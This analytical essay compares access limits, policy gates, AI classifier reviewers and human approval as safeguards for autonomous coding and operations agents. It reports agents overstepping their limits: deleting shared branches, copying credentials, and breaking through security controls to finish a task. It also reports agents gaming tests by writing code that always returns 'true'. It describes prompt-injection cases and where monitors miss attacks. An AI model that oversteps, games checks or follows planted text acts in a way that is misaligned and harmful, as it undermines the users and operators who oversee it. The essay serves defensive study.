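Some engineers would give an agent only the permissions it needs and let it use them without asking. They use many of the same controls as the engineers who blame poor access control when agents cause damage, but they also claim that good limits can replace most approval prompts.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

The shop's engineer could tell the agent never to touch production. The model will usually comply, but it receives the instruction as text, along with the logs, files and error messages it reads during the task. It may misread the instruction, lose track of it in a long session or conclude that an emergency justifies an exception. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for companies that deploy agents, calls instructions alone "a weak defense."

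An access limit doesn't depend on the model, because a separate program enforces it. If the agent's role does not include deleting databases, the database server rejects the command, however good the agent's reasons seem. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of AI risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends that the systems an agent acts on, rather than the model, determine what the agent may do.

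In the risk formula, access limits raise c as well as reducing S. For harmful actions that the role forbids, c is 100% at any hour and any volume of actions, but it is zero for those the role permits unless something else checks them. How well the approach works therefore depends on which actions the team lets the role perform.

### Least privilege

The rule for setting access limits dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the rule applies even where nobody means harm. They compared it to the military's need-to-know rule, under which a security clearance alone does not entitle an officer to read every secret document.

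The paper opens with the example of an airline. A reservation agent can make bookings and cancel them for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for her own flights. The airline may withhold that list from the reservation agent, so that a police request for it goes to the right manager. Even an honest reservation agent does not need the list to do his job.

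Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that systems refuse access by default. A team will forget some commands whether it lists the permitted ones or the forbidden ones. A missing permission stops the agent's work, so somebody finds it quickly, but nobody may notice a missing prohibition until an agent runs the command.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits what a program can do, but someone else may still get the program to use its privileges for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" of this happening at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

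Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form, and have it write debugging notes to any file they named. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file and the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging notes there. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

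The compiler had some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, and it had no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy found no faulty line of code. Permission to write only to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a customer could still have overwritten the statistics. Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that identifies one file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold a token for the statistics file and would need another from the customer for the debugging notes. A customer without access to the billing file would have no token for that file to give the compiler.

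The shop's agent is in a similar position. It works for the engineer, uses the shop's credential and reads text written by strangers.

### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, a model treats text it reads during a task as an instruction. Suppose the shop's logs record visitors' searches, and one visitor types that the approved fix for a startup crash is to send the configuration file to a certain web address. An engineer would never follow an instruction in a search query, but the model receives the engineer's request and the log as text in the same input and may follow either. Hardy's tokens would limit which files the agent could send, but they would not help it distinguish the engineer's instructions from the visitor's.

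With a chat assistant, the planted sentence can produce only bad advice, and the engineer may notice the strange address before pasting the command. An agent can send the file on the next turn of its loop. An agent's accidental errors will usually be minor, but an attacker will look for the most damaging action the agent's permissions allow. Prompt injection can therefore raise both p and S in the formula.

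In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. A file in the repository tells the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent may follow these instructions and propose the change, but it has no permission to merge its own work, and the repository's rules block the package. The attack wastes time but does not reach production.

The AWS security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) shows that commercial tools have had this weakness. Outside researchers found that planted text could make Amazon's coding tools run commands or leak data without anyone confirming the action. AWS responded by requiring a person to confirm the commands involved, though in Kiro only when the user had chosen Supervised mode. Supporters of access limits would have preferred that AWS remove the agent's ability to do harm.

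### What OWASP means by excessive agency

Prompt injection still ranks first on OWASP's 2026 list despite few incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. "Excessive agency" has risen from sixth to third. It covers damaging actions that follow from a model's unexpected or manipulated output, whatever caused that output.

OWASP traces excessive agency to unnecessary tool functions, permissions broader than the task requires, and too much freedom to act without a check. Its main example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The developer picked a mail tool that can also send messages, and an attacker's email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. Either a tool that can only read mail or a login with read-only access would prevent this. The user could also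 press "send" on every message personally.

Only the last of these fixes requires a person's attention, so someone who prefers access limits would choose one of the others. When OWASP (2026) released the new list, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, gave similar advice: "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts".

OWASP recommends avoiding open-ended tools such as a shell and building narrow ones instead, such as a tool that only writes files. This advice suits coding agents poorly, because without a shell they would struggle to run tests or inspect a broken server. Teams usually keep the shell and limit what its commands can reach.

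### How teams build the limits

An agent needs an identity of its own. If it borrows the engineer's login, as Amazon's tools reportedly did before the Cost Explorer outage, it can do whatever the engineer can, and the cloud service's records may not show which of them acted. With a separate role, the shop's agent cannot open the payroll system just because the engineer can, and the team can shut the agent out without locking out the engineer. A separate identity does not prevent harmful actions that the agent's role permits. The role can also be too broad if the agent serves several people. OWASP describes a tool that fetches one user's documents through an account that can open everybody's, which is the same problem the compiler had.

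Short-lived credentials narrow the role further. In OpenAI's design, each new task gets a token tied to the agent, the person who asked and the permitted purpose. The agent's program exchanges the token for a credential that works on one resource, for one kind of action and a short time. For the shop, this could mean an hour of write access to staging. A thief who finds the credential in a log next week cannot use it, and neither can the agent during a later task. Within that hour, the agent can still break staging. Cutting off an agent that has gone wrong also takes two steps, because stopping the task may leave a credential valid, and revoking the credential does not stop work already under way.

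A sandbox has to limit both file and network access, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. With open network access, an agent could send out the keys it finds in the engineer's files. With open file access, it could change the system around it to get network access. The sandbox stops an agent from overwriting files outside the project or contacting an unknown server, but the agent can still damage the project itself. The sandbox also doesn't limit what a cloud credential allows, so an agent that can reach the cloud service from inside the sandbox can still delete a database there.

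Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84% in its internal use. If the same reduction applied to the shop, 1,000 requests a month would fall to 160, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take a little over five hours instead of 33. Anthropic published the figure to launch the feature and did not describe how it measured the reduction. The figure measures how much less people had to approve, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

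Anthropic is more cautious in its current documentation than in the launch post. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and it covers shell commands but not the program's own file tools. Anthropic says the sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete boundary. It also warns that an agent with any network access can leak data it can read, even with the stronger option of running the whole program in a container.

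Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code keeps the real credential for the code repository outside the sandbox. The agent sends each push to a separate program, which checks that the push goes to the permitted branch before attaching the credential. An attacker who takes over the agent can't steal the credential from the sandbox, but can still push bad code to that branch.

Separate accounts for staging and production protect against running the right command in the wrong environment. GitLab's engineer emptied the primary database after mistaking it for the standby. If the shop's agent makes a similar mistake with a staging credential, production rejects the command. Separate accounts cannot stop a faulty change that works on staging and then moves to production in the normal way. They also fail if the two environments share a critical resource, such as a database server.

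### Checking each call at a policy gate

A role can allow or forbid restarting servers, but it usually cannot express a rule such as "restart at most two at a time, and only after the same version has passed its tests". To enforce such a rule, a team can add a policy gate, a program that checks each proposed call against written rules before it runs. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, argues that identity management systems determine who may act, but not whether a particular action should happen now.

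Fatmi's gate first rewrites the call in a standard form, so that two ways of writing the same action get the same decision. It compares the result with the rules and the current state of the system, then permits the action, refuses it or holds it for a person. If it permits the action, it issues a signed pass for that action alone, and the program that carries out commands accepts nothing without one. If the gate fails, the action doesn't run.

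In Fatmi's tests on one developer's computer, half the decisions took 2.24 milliseconds or less, and 95% took less than 10. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly got through. But in normal operation, about seven in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid pass, which Fatmi attributes to faults and malformed requests that the test itself introduced. The prototype is therefore stronger evidence that a gate can be fast than that it can't be bypassed.

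Like a person's approval, a gate's permission can go out of date before the action takes effect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order waits in a queue after approval. Meanwhile, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. A program that relied on the earlier approval would still submit the order. Shajari gives each permission a version number, and the last program before the market rejects any order whose version number is no longer current. Shajari has tested this only with simulated trading.

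Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, describe a gate that also rechecks each permission at the moment of use and accepts it only once. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permission at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. Wu and colleagues state that the gate cannot establish whether the recorded request matches what the person wanted, whether the evidence it receives is true, or whether every route to the action passes through it.

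In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and pays to renew it. Nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract, but a gate could easily miss this because the supplier and the amount are both within the agent's limits. OpenAI's answer is to require independent approval for new commitments, so it does not treat access limits as a full replacement for a person's decision.

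### Recovering from what gets through

Some harmful actions will pass all these limits, so supporters also want teams to make the results reversible. With delayed deletion, a database that the agent deletes disappears from view, but the storage system keeps the data for a set period. This helps only if somebody notices the data is missing before that period ends. The shop's monthly accounts report read `orders-2024` on the morning the agent was going to delete it. With a fourteen-day delay, the data would be gone two weeks before the next report ran and failed. The delay has to be longer than the longest gap between uses, and the agent must not have permission to shorten it.

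A rollback returns a program or its settings to an earlier version. It can end an outage within minutes, but it does not repair records that the faulty version corrupted. If the faulty version changed the structure of the database, the earlier one may not run.

Backups protect against losing the data itself, provided the agent cannot delete them as well. Teams usually keep them in a separate account whose credentials the agent never holds, so even an agent with full control of production cannot destroy the last copy. The shop would still lose everything that changed after the latest backup. It would also need to practise restoring from backups, because a backup program can fail for a long time without anyone noticing, as GitLab's did.

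All three methods reduce S when an agent destroys or breaks something, but not when it leaks customers' addresses, because a leak can't be undone. For confidential data, a team has to rely on limiting what the agent can read and where it can send that data.

### Permissions for the repair agent

OpenAI suggests judging an agent by the most serious thing it can complete before someone or something else has to make a decision. By that standard, the shop might give its repair agent these permissions:

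| Action | Permission | What enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Yes, for the shop's site only | The agent's own read-only role | A log contains a planted instruction or customers' details |
| Edit a branch | Yes, one branch per task | A program that checks each push | The agent writes faulty code, and the reviewer misses it |
| Run tests | Yes, with no internet access | A sandbox | The agent weakens a test so that it passes |
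| Deploy to staging | Yes, for one hour | A short-lived credential for the staging account | Staging breaks and holds up other teams |
| Change production | Only to restore the previous version | A policy gate | The previous version brings back an old bug |
| Delete data | No | No role the agent can use includes it | Faulty code that a person merges deletes data later |

Suppose the missing database setting crashes the site at two in the morning. The agent reads the logs and restores the previous version, so customers can order again within minutes. It then corrects the setting on a branch, runs the tests, tries the fix on staging and opens a pull request, which an engineer reads later that morning. The agent has repaired a live system without an approval prompt, and the most serious change it could make to production on its own was to restore the version that had been running the day before.

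### When tight limits get in the way

The same table works badly for the shop's other failure, the full database server. As intended, it stops the agent from deleting `orders-2024`, but it also stops the agent from deleting temporary files or paying $9 a month for a larger disk. The site stays down until someone wakes up to fix it. The team could have let the agent enlarge a disk for up to $20 a month, but only if someone had foreseen the problem. Critics object that a list of permissions can't cover problems nobody has foreseen, which are the ones where agents are most useful.

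Anthropic's documentation shows a smaller version of the same problem. Docker, a common tool for packaging and running software, does not work in Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most programs that connect directly to a database. Users can exempt these tools from the sandbox, but the tools then run with the user's full access. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people toward less supervised alternatives. Saltzer and Schroeder had the same concern in 1975 and included ease of use among their design principles.

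Exceptions also accumulate. Hardy recalled that at Tymshare, each new clause that let programs open more files created security problems in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke programs that people needed. Eventually, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

OpenAI recommends starting with narrow access for a clearly defined purpose and widening it as the team gains evidence that the limits work. It prefers temporary grants to permanent ones. This approach works well for recurring repairs, because the team learns from each refused request which permission is missing. It helps less when a new kind of failure first occurs, because the agent still has to wait for a person.

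### When harmless permissions combine

Permissions that are safe on their own can allow harm when combined. OpenAI's example is an agent that can read sensitive data and send messages outside the company. The agent may need both abilities for its work, but together they make a leak possible.

A less obvious combination in the shop's table is that the agent can both edit code and deploy it to staging. Suppose the staging site holds a password for the production database because an engineer once needed realistic data for a test. The agent cannot delete production data itself, but it can write a program that does and deploy it to staging, where the program runs with that password. The production data is then deleted, even though every step the agent took was within its permissions. The staging site has the same role here as Tymshare's compiler.

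OpenAI advises teams to test permissions together as well as one at a time, and to repeat the review when a tool gains a new function. The six rows of the table form 15 pairs, which a team could examine in an afternoon, but the 200 operations in the shop's old administrator role form 19,900, not counting sequences of three or more steps. This is another reason to keep roles small, because removing a permission also removes every combination that includes it.

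A gate's decisions can also depend on what the agent has already done. For example, it could block all outgoing data once the agent has read customer records. But the shop's logs contain customers' details, so under this rule the agent could not push its repair after reading them. To allow the push safely, something has to read the change and judge whether it contains a corrected setting or a list of customers. Fixed rules are poor at such judgements, and Anthropic and OpenAI now use a second model for many of these judgements.

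## The view that automated reviewers should take over the checking

Supporters of automated review propose that when fixed rules don't settle whether an action is allowed, a second AI model should check it before it takes effect. A person could usually make the same judgements, but not for every action of an agent that works through the night.

### Why a person may be the weaker check

An agent that runs a command every ten seconds runs 360 an hour. A person spending two minutes on each would need 12 hours to review them. A model can check each command in the time the agent would otherwise spend waiting.

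The other argument is that people stop paying attention to approval requests. Claude Code users accept more than nine in ten. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own code. An engineer reviewing commands on a live system might do much better, but would have to improve greatly on the testers' rate to match auto mode.

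A company can also correct an automated reviewer for all its users at once. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects, the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### What the classifier receives

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* starts with incidents from the company's own log, in which agents deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user intended. Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to guard against such overreach and against honest mistakes about what an action would affect.

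In the first check, a program scans each file, web page or command output that the agent reads and adds a warning if it finds text meant to hijack the agent.

The second check is on the agent's actions. The classifier judges any action that the user's rules don't already decide and that isn't exempt as a routine file edit. Auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to allow every command.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and instructions planted in logs returned by its tools don't reach the classifier directly.

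This design also keeps useful facts from the classifier. If the shop's agent tried to delete `orders-2024`, the classifier would receive "get the site working" and the deletion command, but not the server's record that a report had read the database that morning. It should still block the deletion, because the engineer never mentioned that database. The classifier mostly checks whether the user authorised an action, not whether the agent's reasons for it are true. Anthropic has since given it a few facts, such as whether a code repository is public.

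The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the second stage processes the same input again with step-by-step reasoning. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

### What it blocks and what happens next

More than twenty default rules cover four kinds of action:

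- destroying data for good, or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as a credential it went looking for
- skipping review or interfering with other people's work, for example by deploying to production

The classifier then checks whether an exception applies or the user clearly asked for the action. In one case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block the cancellation because the job might belong to someone else.

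When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer approach without working around the block, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. If the blocks reach a set limit, auto mode normally turns to the user, but it ends the run if the run is unattended. The classifier also checks when one agent hands a task to another, because the second agent would otherwise treat the first one's instruction as the user's.

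### False alarms and misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a set of 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions. It let through 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data.

The practical effect of these rates depends on the share of actions that are harmful, which Anthropic does not report. The table applies the 0.4% and 17% rates to 10,000 actions that reach the classifier, using three hypothetical values for that share.

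| Share harmful | Harmful actions | Missed | Correctly blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 17 | 83 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 40 |

Two-thirds of the blocks in the first row are correct, but fewer than one in five are in the second, even though the classifier is equally accurate in both.

The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the first row could have from 9 to 30 misses. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing.

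The first stage alone would miss only 6.6% of harmful actions but would block 8.5% of harmless ones. In the first row, that means about 7 misses and 840 false alarms. By adding the second stage, Anthropic accepted ten more harmful actions to avoid 800 needless blocks. That is a good trade if the ten actions only delete scratch files, but not if one of them deletes the customer database.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwriting the branch's history. Anthropic says it has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It calls auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. When it made auto mode the default in August 2026, it still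 advised people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different work.

### How OpenAI's reviewer compares

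OpenAI's Auto-review checks far fewer actions, because most of Codex's actions stay inside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that this was true of 9,280 actions in an illustrative sample of 10,000 from OpenAI's own use. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and asked the user after three.

Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions in a synthetic test. This figure is not directly comparable with auto mode's 83% on real cases, because invented examples may be easier to recognise. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no guarantees and cannot protect against a model that hides its intentions, partly because it does not review actions inside the sandbox.

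Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 720 prompt injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for Claude and 19.03% for Codex. Auto-review stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would have worked on Codex. Claude models resisted nearly all attacks even without auto mode, so auto mode contributed very little to their result. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the comparison.

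### AI review of finished code

AI models also review pull requests after the agent has finished its work. OpenAI deliberately lets its code reviewer miss some bugs so that it raises fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that bothers them too often. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) weighs the saving from a correct comment against the cost of checking it and the harm from a false one. If a bug would cost the shop $100, checking a comment costs $15 and a false alarm costs another $20, the reviewer should comment only when it is at least 29% sure. The reviewer should raise even a faint suspicion of a bug that could delete the customer database.

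The automated reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code. These figures suggest that many comments are useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI calls over-reliance a serious risk, because a team may take a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

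### Agents that answer alerts first

Some engineers would also put agents in charge of responding when a live system fails. Boris Tane, who is building a company called polylane on this idea, argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that teams keep alerts rare only because each one may wake an engineer. If an agent answered first, a team could monitor thousands of weak signals, such as a page that has become 3% slower. The agent would close false alarms, investigate real ones, fix what it can and wake a person only for something new.

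Tane recommends that a team start small by picking its noisiest alert, giving an agent read-only access, and comparing the agent's conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. Even in the full version, engineers would still accept or reject many repairs as pull requests.

Anthropic already uses an agent in this way for failures in the system that builds and tests its code. The company's *Claude on call*, which promotes the product, reports that the agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Engineers review and merge most fixes, though a separate agent can turn new features up or down by itself. A fast analysis can still be wrong, because models are prone to confuse correlation with causation even though they are superhuman at reading logs, according to Palcuie in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. Palcuie works on reliability at Anthropic, so this caution goes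 against the company's commercial interest.

### Code that no person has read

StrongDM, a security software company, bars its staff from writing or reviewing code, according to its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. People write specifications and scenarios, and agents write code until it satisfies both.

StrongDM's agents soon found shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test. The team therefore began to store many scenarios outside the code, where the agents could not rewrite them to match the code. A scenario describes something a user wants to accomplish, and a model judges whether the software achieves it. The team also built copies of services such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services.

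McCarthy gives no defect rates, and StrongDM offers its tools to others, so the account shows that a company can work this way but not how reliable the software is. Passing tests is weak evidence by itself. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) counts 6,973 proposed fixes to Django, a widely used web framework, that passed their tests. A later set of verdicts rejected 1,162 of them, about one in six.

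The people who approve such code have not read it, which also weakens the argument from responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that this reverses how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. StrongDM could reply that its staff answer for the scenarios rather than for the code. A customer would then at least have someone to hold responsible when a scenario is missing.

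### Failures that nobody has seen before

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects agents to fix many incidents but worries about the one they can't fix. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) starts from the principle that the more situations a control system must handle, the more complex it needs to be. The complexity that lets an agent deal with many kinds of failure also makes its behaviour hard for people to predict.

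In the shop, an agent might mistake a slow database for a broken one, restart it during a backup, and then try to rebuild it. By the time an engineer wakes up, they have to understand both the original fault and whatever the agent has done since. The agent may also still be making changes, and Hochstein can imagine engineers having to fight it for control.

Tane expects the agent to call a person when it meets a new problem, but the agent must first recognise that the problem is new. An agent that is confidently wrong will keep trying. Limiting the agent's permissions is a better answer. A read-only agent can't make an outage worse, though it can't end one either. A team could make an agent with more access stop after its first failed repair.

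Hochstein's post is a prediction, which he supports with aviation disasters and an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke through security controls to finish a task. If he is right, teams will have trouble noticing the danger in advance, because months of quick repairs will lower the average loss in their records while the rare incident that dominates S gets worse.

### When two models share a blind spot

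A second reviewer helps only with the harmful actions that the first one misses:

**combined miss rate = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses**

Suppose two automated reviewers each miss 17% of harmful actions. If their errors are unrelated, about three in every 100 harmful actions get past both. If the second reviewer misses 60% of what the first missed, about ten do. If they have exactly the same blind spots, all 17 do, and the second reviewer adds expense without catching anything more.

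An automated reviewer will probably share some errors with the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

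The problem may be worse when the reviewer checks code from a model like itself. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and the reviewer found a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. Such pairings are common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that an agent wrote and an AI tool reviewed. Only 45,269, or 18%, had a review from a different product.

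In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that even a different model can compare the code only with the code itself. In a small experiment, four AI tools reviewed five functions, each with one planted bug that broke a specialist rule. One function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude called the swapped values correct in all five of its reviews, while Google's Gemini caught the mistake every time. All four tools missed a bug that broke a medical coding rule in every review.

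### How supporters answer

One answer is to use different models, and some evidence supports it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents that Claude had written. A fresh Claude session found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 and missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 54, so they shared some blind spots but far from all. Two Claude sessions together found only 64. However, two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer. The study is also a preprint, and nobody checked its automatic scoring by hand.

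How a team combines the reviewers' verdicts matters too. In a test of 15 models on legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A safety check can instead block an action whenever any reviewer flags it, but this causes more false alarms. Two reviewers that each block 0.4% of harmless actions could together block up to 0.8%.

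Zietsman proposes writing down what the software must do as tests that a program can run. Such tests caught every planted bug in his experiments, though he wrote them knowing where the bugs were. StrongDM's external scenarios follow the same idea. For the shop, a recorded rule that the accounts department needs `orders-2024` would protect the database even if every model classified it as unused.

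Auto mode's 17% figure already reflects some of the effect of shared errors, because the 52 cases were Claude's own mistakes and a Claude model judged them. Synthetic tests lack this advantage. Backslash Security, which sells security products, questions whether one model should guard another but still considers the classifier "almost certainly better than the human it replaces".

A team could also have a person review the commands the classifier allows, since people should make different mistakes from a model. In Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers, auto mode's classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. As a rough estimate, the classifier and a person together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937.

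## Do people catch errors when asked to approve?

In the risk formula, c is the share of harmful actions that a checkpoint stops in time. When a person approves each action, c depends on how often they recognise and refuse harmful requests. Few studies have measured this, and the most commonly quoted figure doesn't measure it.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode. Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97% in August 2026. The company blames approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to requests when they face many of them.

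A careful person would also approve nearly everything, because nearly everything an agent asks to do is harmless. In the shop's invented month, agents propose 1,000 actions and ten are harmful, so an engineer with perfect judgement would approve 99%. Suppose two engineers each approve 93%. One refuses the ten harmful requests and 60 harmless ones, perhaps because a different approach seemed better, so this engineer's c is 100%. The other refuses 70 requests at random, which stops 0.7 of the ten harmful ones on average, so this engineer's c is 7%.

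Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of single permission requests, so the same users do push back on an agent. The difference is weaker evidence that they neglect permission prompts, because a plan contains many choices a user might want to change, while most single commands contain few.

To measure c, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. The simplest way is to plant them.

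### One dangerous command per session

In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands. At that rate, an engineer at the shop would stop one or two of the ten harmful actions each month.

Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each planted command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

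The overall 13.6% may underestimate the rate in real work, since the testers had little to lose. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so an engineer on a live system might refuse far more of them and still miss a deletion that looks like part of the repair.

### People with nothing to do but supervise

People refused much more often in a second experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any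 amount or recipient.

Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, the person decided on every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. In the third, the person began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

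| Arrangement | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people to whom the model referred actions, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but the original randomised sample showed a similar pattern.

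The rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision for later. For private information, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", even though "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and no necessary ones. When prompted, people approved 133 of the 199 requests for overreaching actions, or two-thirds. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

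People had therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. In the other two groups, they had approved every one. Across the whole experiment, people approved 371 of the 386 overreaching actions that ran, or 96%.

Some participants approved actions they had ruled out minutes earlier. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them what the assistant should do in several example situations. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to an action that later came up as a prompt, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it. Participants also reported a strong sense of control in all three arrangements, so a team can't judge its approval process by asking approvers whether they feel in control.

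Yan's experiment cannot show why people who wrote rules approved more. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already been careful. They also saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, so their prompts did not exactly match those in the other groups.

The second arrangement is relevant to the proposal to ask people less often. The model referred all seven overreaching actions but only three of the necessary ones, so overreaching actions made up 70% of the prompts instead of 39%. People still refused no more of them than those who were asked about all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, so asking less often might still help over a working week. But it doesn't help someone who looks at an overreaching request and thinks it is fine.

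Some of this overreach was probably welcome. Nobody had asked the agent to phone the airport and confirm the flight, but 98 of the 109 people who saw that request agreed to it. Without that item, people asked to approve every action blocked 68% of the overreach instead of 60%. The item closest to a coding agent's mistakes was the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. Of the 34 people asked to approve every action, 12 allowed it.

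Yan's participants stopped about two-thirds of the unwanted actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped about one in seven. Yan's participants read plain descriptions rather than shell commands, supervising was their whole task, and overreach was common enough for them to expect it. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Neither group had anything real to lose, either, so no single value of c in the formula should be treated as a fact about people.

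### What software practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents at work, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher.

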